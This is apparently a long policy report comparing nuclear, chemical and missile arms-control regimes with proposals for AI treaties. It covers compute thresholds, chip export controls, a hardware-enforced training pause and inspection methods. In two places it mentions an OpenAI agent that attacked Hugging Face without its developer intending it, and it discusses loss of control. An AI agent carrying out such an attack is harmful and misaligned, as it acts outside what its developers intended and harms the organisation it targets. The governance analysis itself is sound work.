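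Kemp and colleagues think the omission now matters. Many designers of new reactors want fuel enriched to 19.75%, in amounts from hundreds to thousands of kilograms per reactor. Kemp and colleagues estimate that uranium above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and they recommend a limit of 10 to 12% for power reactors. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find this unconvincing and want a limit that weighs the risk against the fuel's benefits. In January 2025 the US nuclear security agency planned to commission a study from the National Academies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). The IAEA's figures show how artificial the 20% line is, since a significant quantity is 380 kg of uranium at 19.75% but 125 kg at 20%.

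The significant quantity is open to dispute too. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that it is often mistaken for the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. Once an inspectorate has built its budget around a threshold, changing the threshold becomes a political fight. This is manageable for the nuclear regime because the physics doesn't change, but an AI regime would have to change its thresholds far more often.

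### Chemicals and their purposes

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. They could not rely on a purity or weight threshold, because many poisons are also ordinary industrial goods. Under Article II, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

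Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It does not go out of date, because the ban covers a new nerve agent from the day someone makes it as a weapon, even if the negotiators did not know of it.

Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, though, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that determine what members must declare and what the OPCW inspects. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential for use as weapons, and hardly any other use. Schedule 2 covers key precursors with more commercial value, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The treaty's annex (in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists) states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

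Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Industry makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for any inspectorate to follow, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*. But it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to kill people. The convention therefore bans much more than it inspects, and it depends on investigators to discover banned uses it doesn't inspect for after they happen. The Trench adds that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general criterion, which would make the ban much narrower.

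### Objects that satellites could count

American and Soviet negotiators in the 1970s needed limits that each side could check from a distance, so they counted large objects. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers combined. In the agreed starting count from November 1978, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the United States had 2,284 and the Soviet Union had 2,504, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up 104. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did.

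*1979 SALT II* (1979) defines heavy bombers as named types, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95, plus any future type that could do the same job as well or better. The agreed statements, which the Federation of American Scientists also keeps, exempted a plane of a listed type from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences" that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's work. An air-launched ballistic missile counted as carrying several warheads if either side had flight-tested its type with several, regardless of how many that missile actually carried.

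This method nearly failed with cruise missiles. In his foreword to a monograph by Huisken, Robert O'Neill explains that nobody could reliably tell a cruise missile's range or type of warhead by looking at it, watching its test flights or noting what carried it. Largely for that reason, cruise missiles became one of the most contentious issues in the talks. AI is more like cruise missiles than bombers, since two identical racks of chips can be doing entirely different work.

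### What an AI treaty could count

A treaty could restrict uses of AI, capabilities, model weights, chips or training compute.

A rule about uses would follow the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would ban the use of any model for listed purposes, such as making biological weapons, and allow other uses. The rule would remain useful as models change, but it would apply only when somebody intended the banned use. Unlike a chemical, an AI agent can carry out an attack that its developer did not intend, as OpenAI's agent did against Hugging Face in July 2026. The rule would therefore cover misuse but not loss of control, which many advocates of a treaty fear most.

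Capabilities are closer to the danger, but harder to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and finds the science of testing immature. Small changes to the wording of a test can shift a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The review also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be of little help to a would-be attacker. Righetti would prefer tests that settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would put the burden on developers to show that a model is safe. Both approaches come late, because a finished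 model already has weights that can be stolen.

Model weights are easy to define but hard to track. A treaty could name particular models, as SALT II named bombers, and add any later model that performs as well or better. It could also classify every copy of a model by what any one copy had done in tests, much as the flight-test rule did. A limit on the number of weights would be cruder. Several of the proposals favor training compute because it correlates with the number of weights and is easier to monitor.

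That leaves chips and training compute, which people often confuse because the abbreviations for their units are so similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) separates FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number of operations a machine can do each second. A rule can limit a data centre's capacity in FLOPS or the amount of computation a developer uses in FLOP. One figure given for the size of a cluster is 10²⁰ FLOPS, which is 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each.

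### A training run against the thresholds

Suppose a company runs exactly that cluster for 90 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and this run used about 31 times that amount. It also used about three times the 10²⁶ FLOP at which President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 also started from 10²⁶. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹ from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI.

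| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Time for the example cluster to reach it | Chips that would reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 25 seconds | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 42 minutes | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 7 hours | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, PauseAI | 2.9 days | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | Former US order, SB 1047 | 29 days | 100,000 |

These thresholds would produce very different treaties. A threshold of 10²⁶ would regulate a few companies with very large facilities. A threshold of 10²¹ would also cover anyone who runs one good chip for a month, and inspectors would face the same problem as with chlorine. The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. A developer that crosses the EU's threshold takes on extra duties, whereas Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory go beyond 10²³ and would ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵, including the run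 in this example.

The third column also roughly corresponds to what the IAEA calls conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A cluster used to answer customers' questions could switch to training and pass 10²⁵ operations in under three days, so monthly visits would be much too infrequent.

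Researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only the operations in the main stage of training, or also those in later stages and those a model uses when it runs. If only the main stage counted, a developer could stop it just short of the threshold and do the rest in a stage that doesn't count. Models that improve their answers by working on them for longer make the problem worse, since part of their ability comes from the compute they use when they run.

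### Why a fixed number goes stale

Better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less training compute. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, estimated that the compute required for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a model takes *C* operations today, an equally good one takes

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

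after *t* months. A model that needs 10²⁶ now would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁵ in about 27 months, when it would be far below a 10²⁶ threshold. The estimate is loose. Its range runs from 5 to 14 months per halving, which puts the tenfold drop anywhere between 17 months and almost four years. The data also stop in 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, they will supervise more and more unremarkable models while missing some capable ones. This is a serious problem if the aim is to keep a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, from spreading. It is less so if the aim is to watch the leading developers, who will probably keep using the most compute.

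Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators give models a broad set of tests and lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than its predecessors. But there is a limit to how far they can lower it. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²¹ in about 11 years, which one chip could do in a month. An 11-year extrapolation is unreliable, but compute thresholds seem likely to stay useful for years rather than decades.

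The falling price of running a model is a separate trend, and a regulator who used it to adjust a training threshold would get the threshold badly wrong. The 280-fold drop for models at the level of GPT-3.5 was in the price users pay, which reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and competition as well as better methods. Developers can even make a model cheaper to run without saving any compute in training. For example, a model with 200 billion weights trained on 100 trillion fragments of text takes as many operations to train as one with a trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments, yet it costs about a fifth as much to run.

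### Is AI too intangible to control?

Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, objected to the nuclear model within weeks of OpenAI's proposal, in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Like Afina and Lewis, he doubted that anyone had shown how AI could cause a catastrophe. He also argued, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, that AI is intangible and so can't be safeguarded the way nuclear material is. A model contains no substance that inspectors could weigh as they weigh plutonium.

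Advocates of compute governance argue that rules can cover the chips used to train a model. Sastry and colleagues, whom Scholefield and colleagues quote, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it and regulators can count it. These properties depend heavily on a supply chain in which a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips.

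AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, accepts that chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium but doubts that they are similar enough. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese firms will eventually learn to make their own. The smuggling weakens the case for the highest compute thresholds less than it might seem, because a few thousand smuggled chips could not reach 10²⁶ in a reasonable time, by the table above. But ten thousand could reach 10²⁵ in a month, and efficiency gains make each smuggled chip more useful every year.

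In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich challenges the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. She writes that most nuclear proliferation crises were about where the line was. States settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The 20% limit supports her account, since a US official chose it to keep research reactors useful and experts still argue about it 70 years later.

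So the lack of a natural boundary is a weak argument against drawing one for AI. But Röhrlich's reply only partly applies to AI. People who argue over whether to set the limit at 10, 12 or 20% enrichment all accept that fuel at 4% will not explode, so they can leave most of the world's power reactors out of the argument. Nobody can name an amount of compute below which a model will always be harmless. Negotiators can agree on 10²⁵ operations as easily as on 20% enrichment, perhaps more easily, but they would have to keep renegotiating the threshold.

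### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Chips have a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium. The chips that train a dangerous model can also forecast the weather or run a hospital's records, and they have no property equivalent to uranium's enrichment level. States have limited technologies with civilian uses before, including rockets and ships, but the military versions usually looked different or were kept in different places. Chips also emit no identifying signature, and a chip used for a forbidden training run is physically the same as one that was not. A large data centre can be detected from its power supply, but that reveals only its size.

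Chips can be reused, so in this respect they resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium rather than the uranium itself. The cluster in the example could repeat its training run four times a year. On this comparison, training compute corresponds to the work of enrichment, and the model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium.

The comparison with nuclear material fails most seriously for the trained model itself. Nuclear accounting works because material is conserved. If someone removes 25 kg of uranium-235 from a store, the store is 25 kg short, and a careful inspector may notice. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy can be copied again with almost no effort. Defining a "significant quantity" of weights makes no sense, since one copy is enough. A rule based on chips or training compute can therefore govern how a model is trained, but once the weights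 have been released or stolen, it can only limit how many chips people have to run them on.

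## Export controls agreed among supplier countries

Countries that make a sensitive product can agree among themselves on who may buy it, without waiting for the buyers to sign a treaty. Nuclear exporters have done this since the 1970s, and chips have even fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment did.

### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. The next year seven exporters began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004 and which now has 48 participating governments.

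The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) describes two control lists. The Trigger List, from 1978, covers material and equipment made especially for nuclear use. Selling anything on it "triggers" a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The other list, from 1992, covers dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also help build a bomb.

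Suppose a German company wants to sell a large vacuum pump that is on the dual-use list. It applies to the German government, which decides under German law, and the group has no vote. If Germany refuses, it notifies the other governments, which should consult Germany before approving the same sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. It makes restraint a little easier, because a government is more willing to give up a sale if it expects that a competitor won't take the order. Since 2004, the group has also expected governments to require a licence for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear weapon.

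The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group has no treaty, secretariat or general budget. This informality made the group easy to start, but every change needs consensus. A full review of the lists began in 2010 and produced 54 amendments by 2013. A list of controlled chips that took three years to revise would be at least a generation behind the products on sale.

The group has mostly reacted to failures. It was inactive from 1978 to 1991 and added the dual-use list after the discovery that Iraq had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build equipment on the Trigger List.

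### CoCom, a control list aimed at a rival

The United States and its allies already controlled exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. Its members were most of NATO, Japan and, near the end, Australia. They kept lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial technology, and a member generally needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for a listed item. This rule was stricter than that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where each government consults the others and then decides for itself.

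Some controlled goods still reached the Soviet Union despite CoCom. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviets milling machines for ship propellers, with computer controls from Norway's Kongsberg, and American officials feared that the machines would make Soviet submarines quieter. CoCom's members also quarrelled for decades over how much trade to give up. After the Cold War the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom. It includes Russia, gives no member a veto over another's sales, and needs consensus to change its control lists. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it as one of the models for their "pause button" on AI compute, but it would be a weak model for controls that Russia opposed.

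The Nuclear Suppliers Group and CoCom used similar export controls for different purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group because they wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries, whereas CoCom existed to hold the Soviet Union back. American controls on AI chips have so far been much closer to CoCom's.

### What the Khan network showed

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan bought many of these parts in Europe, sometimes as components that export control lists did not yet cover. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It had parts made in Malaysia and shipped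 through Dubai, both outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The seizure of a cargo bound for Libya exposed the trade in 2003.

Khan did not need Urenco's best machines, because a country that wanted only a few bombs could manage with a design that was decades old. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the partners' early centrifuges each did at most one unit of enrichment work a year, and by 2004 their best were approaching 100. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, so about 5,000 of the early machines, or 50 of the best, could do it in a year.

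### Did nuclear export controls stop anyone?

The strongest evidence against relying on supply controls comes from Scott Kemp's study of the history of centrifuge development in some 20 countries, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Kemp concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had done so with minimal technical and human resources. In his account, the technology had not advanced, but countries' own engineering had improved.

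Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had faded in the 1970s and 1980s, but that running a research programme remained hard. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions, and thought export controls could make such internal problems worse. Most countries that had mastered centrifuges never built a weapon, which he attributed to their ties with other countries, the lack of a serious threat, and norms against the bomb. He wanted policy to focus on why states want nuclear weapons.

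This is good evidence that supply controls cannot permanently stop a competent government, but weaker evidence that they achieve nothing, because a country that eventually built a centrifuge may still have lost years to them. Libya tried for much of three decades before buying from Khan, which suggests that its own efforts had failed and that one leak could largely make up for that failure. A delay can also be valuable if the government that wanted the bomb loses power in the meantime, or if diplomats have time to change its mind.

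Kemp's argument applies to the spread of a fixed AI capability, which takes less compute to reach every year. It does not apply to a rival trying to match the leader, which has to keep up with chips that improve every year or two. Older chips would not be enough for that, whereas a 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a weapon.

### The narrow points in the chip supply chain

The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, each machine costs about $200 million and needs a Dutch permit to be exported. ASML gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading chips, and three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) dominate production of the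 high-speed memory used with them.

According to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a smuggler could carry centrifuge drawings in a briefcase, but one ASML machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China has come closest to building the whole chip supply chain at home. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China has the second-best type of lithography machine but still has to import other components.

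China has leverage of its own, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment also needs.

### American controls, from selling chips to renting them

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from ordering through affiliates abroad. Many then rented computing power from data centres overseas, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts much of this by requiring an American licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

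Smuggling continued throughout. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, which together could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about eight weeks.

To enforce the controls, officials need to know where a chip is, who is using it and for what. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks for all three that could be in place in about a year. The remote-access rule relies mostly on checking who is using the chip, since a rented chip never moves.

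The controls seem to have left China far behind in hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That compares only two sites, but Gomes cites national figures that put China's share of world AI supercomputer performance at about 15%, a fifth of the American share. Yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by months, a much smaller gap than in hardware. Rented and smuggled chips probably explain part of the difference, as do better methods and training on the output of American models.

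The November rule is therefore a harder test than the earlier ones. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, told AFP that the rule and American companies' efforts to stop Chinese labs copying their models together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access completely. People with an interest in the outcome made these predictions within weeks of the rule.

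The United States has also controlled a model directly. In June, the Commerce Department issued an order by private letter, and Anthropic's model went offline the same day. According to the former official Chris McGuire on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the order covered remote access from abroad and use by foreign nationals inside the United States. A group that decides by consensus could not have acted so quickly, but other supplier countries had no chance to object.

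### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance.

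China's draft does not restrict foreigners' remote use of its models, while American rules now restrict Chinese customers' remote access to chips. Neither government consults the other before granting a licence, so their control lists do not amount to a supplier group. If both governments wanted to keep some dangerous capability from terrorists or smaller states, they could still compare lists and share notices of refused sales, as they already do for nuclear goods. The exemption for public releases would be the main obstacle, because there is no sale to refuse when anyone can download the weights.

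### A pause built into the hardware

In early October, more than two dozen researchers proposed using the same chokepoints to stop everyone, including the United States, from training new frontier models for about ten years. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, calls their plan a "hardwired" pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making "inference-only" chips, which run finished models. Governments would register existing training-capable chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as the new chips arrived.

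Inference-only chips are possible because training and inference need somewhat different operations. Both pass data forward through the model, but training also works backwards to adjust the weights. An inference-only chip would make that backward step impractical. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds one approved model's weights into the circuit, so the chip cannot run anything else. Chips with built-in weights exist, but few companies want hardware tied to a model that will soon be out of date. A pause in AI development would make them a better investment because models would stay current for longer.

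Krueger estimates that governments could find more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian is optimistic because businesses record such expensive equipment and deduct it from their taxes. But the remainder could still matter. If the world had ten million suitable chips, 0.1% would be 10,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, so 10,000 equally good chips would need at least 40 to 60 months to do the same training. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, a run that began two years into the pause would need an eighth of that time, or five to eight months.

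This is close to a worst case. The cheat would have to gather every missing chip, would end up with a model only as good as one from 2026, and would need methods to keep improving just as fast when few people had chips to experiment on. Still, it suggests that ten years is optimistic unless searches for hidden chips continue. Eichengreen and colleagues concede in their essay, which Mint published in English, that better training methods would make cheating easier to hide, and that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips.

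There are engineering objections too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that users could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort. Designers would have to deliberately make future chips bad at training, which the report estimates might take one to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) doubts that the line between training and inference will stay clear enough to regulate. When the late stages of training use scored tasks, generating the model's attempts is itself inference, so flexible inference chips could do most of the computation and leave only the adjustments to the model for a small hidden cluster. Chips with fixed weights would prevent this, but they would also prevent developers from repairing a faulty model.

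The pause also would not remove existing dangers. The agent that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had already trained. Chips that run only approved models would have helped only if the approval process had caught the problem.

### Can suppliers act without the target's consent?

Export controls can work for a time without the consent of the countries they target. India and Pakistan never agreed to nuclear export controls, and China did not agree to the chip controls. But the controls do need the consent of other suppliers, and there are few suppliers of chips. If the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea stopped cooperating, the American rules would be much less effective.

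But all this evidence concerns delay. Wesley Holliday, the philosopher on the team that proposed the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that they studied only a plan in which both the United States and China want to pause and can verify that the other is doing so. The team does not claim that suppliers could impose the pause on China. Fithian thinks a superpower that refused could "be slowed down a lot", but with much greater difficulty. A pause that China had not accepted would also require the United States to stop training while China continued more slowly, which no American government has been willing to consider.

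### Do controls drive the target away from a treaty?

Chip controls give China more reason to build its own supply. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on in-house chips. But Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so the controls strengthened an existing policy. They also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy better foreign chips.

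The evidence that controls make a target refuse a treaty is weaker. India stayed outside the NPT through more than three decades of restrictions and kept its weapons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that allowed sales to India's civilian facilities. In return, India separated these from its military ones, accepted IAEA safeguards on them and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. These commitments were real but far fewer than the NPT would have required, and other countries learned that a state with enough patience and a large enough market could have nuclear weapons and still take part in civilian nuclear trade.

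Export controls could even make a treaty more attractive to China, because the United States could offer to lift some of them in return. China has little use for access to foreign models, but it would value chips it cannot make or buy. The offer will become less valuable as Huawei and others catch up, so the United States would have to make it fairly soon and be willing to lift controls meant to keep China behind. Licences for rented computing would be the safest offer, since the United States could revoke them but could not recall chips it had shipped.

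## Declarations, inspections and other ways to check compliance

If the United States lifted chip controls in return for Chinese limits on training, each government would want to know whether the other was keeping its promise. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this kind of question for more than 60 years, mostly with ledgers, seals and radiation detectors.

### How the IAEA checks a country's nuclear material

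The process starts with a declaration. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for NPT states without nuclear weapons, a government lists its nuclear facilities and the material in them and gives the IAEA the floor plans. Operators keep accounts of the material that enters or leaves, and the government sends these accounts to the IAEA.

A declaration helps even if it is false, because a government that has to report what it keeps at each site must tell a much more detailed lie, which is easier to catch (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping papers listed a different purpose, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely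 a secret reactor.

Inspectors then visit the declared facilities, typically every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA (2020) compares the inspectors' work to a bank audit. Inspectors check the facility's books against the state's reports, and check that the material is there. They count and weigh containers, point radiation detectors at them, and send some samples to laboratories in Austria. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large theft from a few, and precise measurements of a random selection to detect small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

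Measurements of loose nuclear material never add up exactly, because each has some error. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, even if none was stolen. Inspectors therefore calculate the largest discrepancy that measurement error could explain and investigate anything larger.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The simplest seal is a loop of wire with unique markings, which nobody can open without leaving evidence. Other seals contain a small battery-powered circuit that logs each opening. In 2018 the IAEA had around 275 inspectors, and about 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in place. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can still rely on their last count.

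Inspectors cannot keep track of nuclear material once a state stops letting them in. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that for a year it had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which inspectors had previously measured.

Analysts at IAEA headquarters compare the declarations and inspection results with satellite pictures, scientific papers, trade records and tips from other governments. If something is inconsistent, the agency asks the state to explain and may request extra access. It draws a conclusion about each state once a year. How much it can conclude depends on powers it acquired only after a serious failure.

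### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a secret bomb programme. Iraq had hidden part of it at a nuclear site they had been visiting, in buildings they did not enter.

Comprehensive safeguards agreements were poor at finding secret facilities. Baker reports that experts have offered several explanations for this weakness, though with little evidence. The negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants and thought that most states could not build everything they needed on their own. The IAEA also missed secret work in Iran, Libya and Syria. Yet by Baker's account, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. Governments that wanted to cheat mostly did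 so where inspectors were not looking. Negotiators of an AI treaty would repeat the mistake if they provided for thorough inspections of declared data centres and assumed that nobody could hide another one.

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to close the gap. A state that adopts it must also report on its uranium mines, nuclear waste, nuclear-related research that uses no nuclear material, and manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and may ask to take samples elsewhere. They wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, and a laboratory examines the particles they pick up, some of which are thousandths of a millimetre across. At three suspected sites in Iran, inspectors found particles of processed uranium that the government struggled to explain.

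The Additional Protocol is voluntary. As of 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force, according to the IAEA. Even with the protocol, the IAEA relies heavily on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. The IAEA mainly adds credibility, since few governments would impose sanctions based on a rival's intelligence alone.

Baker found no known case of a state secretly building enrichment or similar plants while the protocol applied to it. Iran did carry out some undeclared activities, but inspectors detected them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the protocol is much newer than the comprehensive agreements and a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign it.

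It also takes years to become confident that a country has no secret facilities, even when the country cooperates. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states with a protocol. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any more. The figures for 2025 were 75 and 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

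### Missiles, chemicals and germs

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without any international agency. In the arms talks of the early 1970s, the Soviets rejected inspectors because they feared espionage, so the first agreements relied on satellites. But in 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side told the other where its missiles were and sent its own inspectors to count and measure the other's. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

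A total ban was easier to verify than a limit, since a single banned missile anywhere was a violation. Anyone developing a new one would also have had to test it in flight, which radar could detect. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia was harder to monitor because it still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one. About 30 American monitors lived next to the plant and checked anything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. They did not go inside, which helped protect the factory's secrets. American negotiators later dropped this arrangement from the New START treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

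Inspections under the INF Treaty verified the destruction of the old missiles, but the right to inspect expired in 2001. When the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a new missile that the treaty banned, it relied on its own intelligence.

The OPCW's inspectors visit declared chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles members had declared. Inspectors learn little about undeclared weapons this way. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a military nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

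Any OPCW member can demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that these inspections can begin with as little as 12 hours' notice. But no member requested one in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it knew where to look. It also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the other government may demand an inspection in return.

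The rules for these inspections also let the host protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. This is sensible at a chemical plant, where much of the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but at a data centre it would hide most of what inspectors need to examine.

The BWC still has no inspectorate. Its members exchange yearly declarations, but nobody checks them and many governments do not send one. Members negotiated over a verification protocol for several years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. The same objection would apply to AI, because an AI developer's trade secrets are at least as valuable as a drug company's.

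### Counting chips

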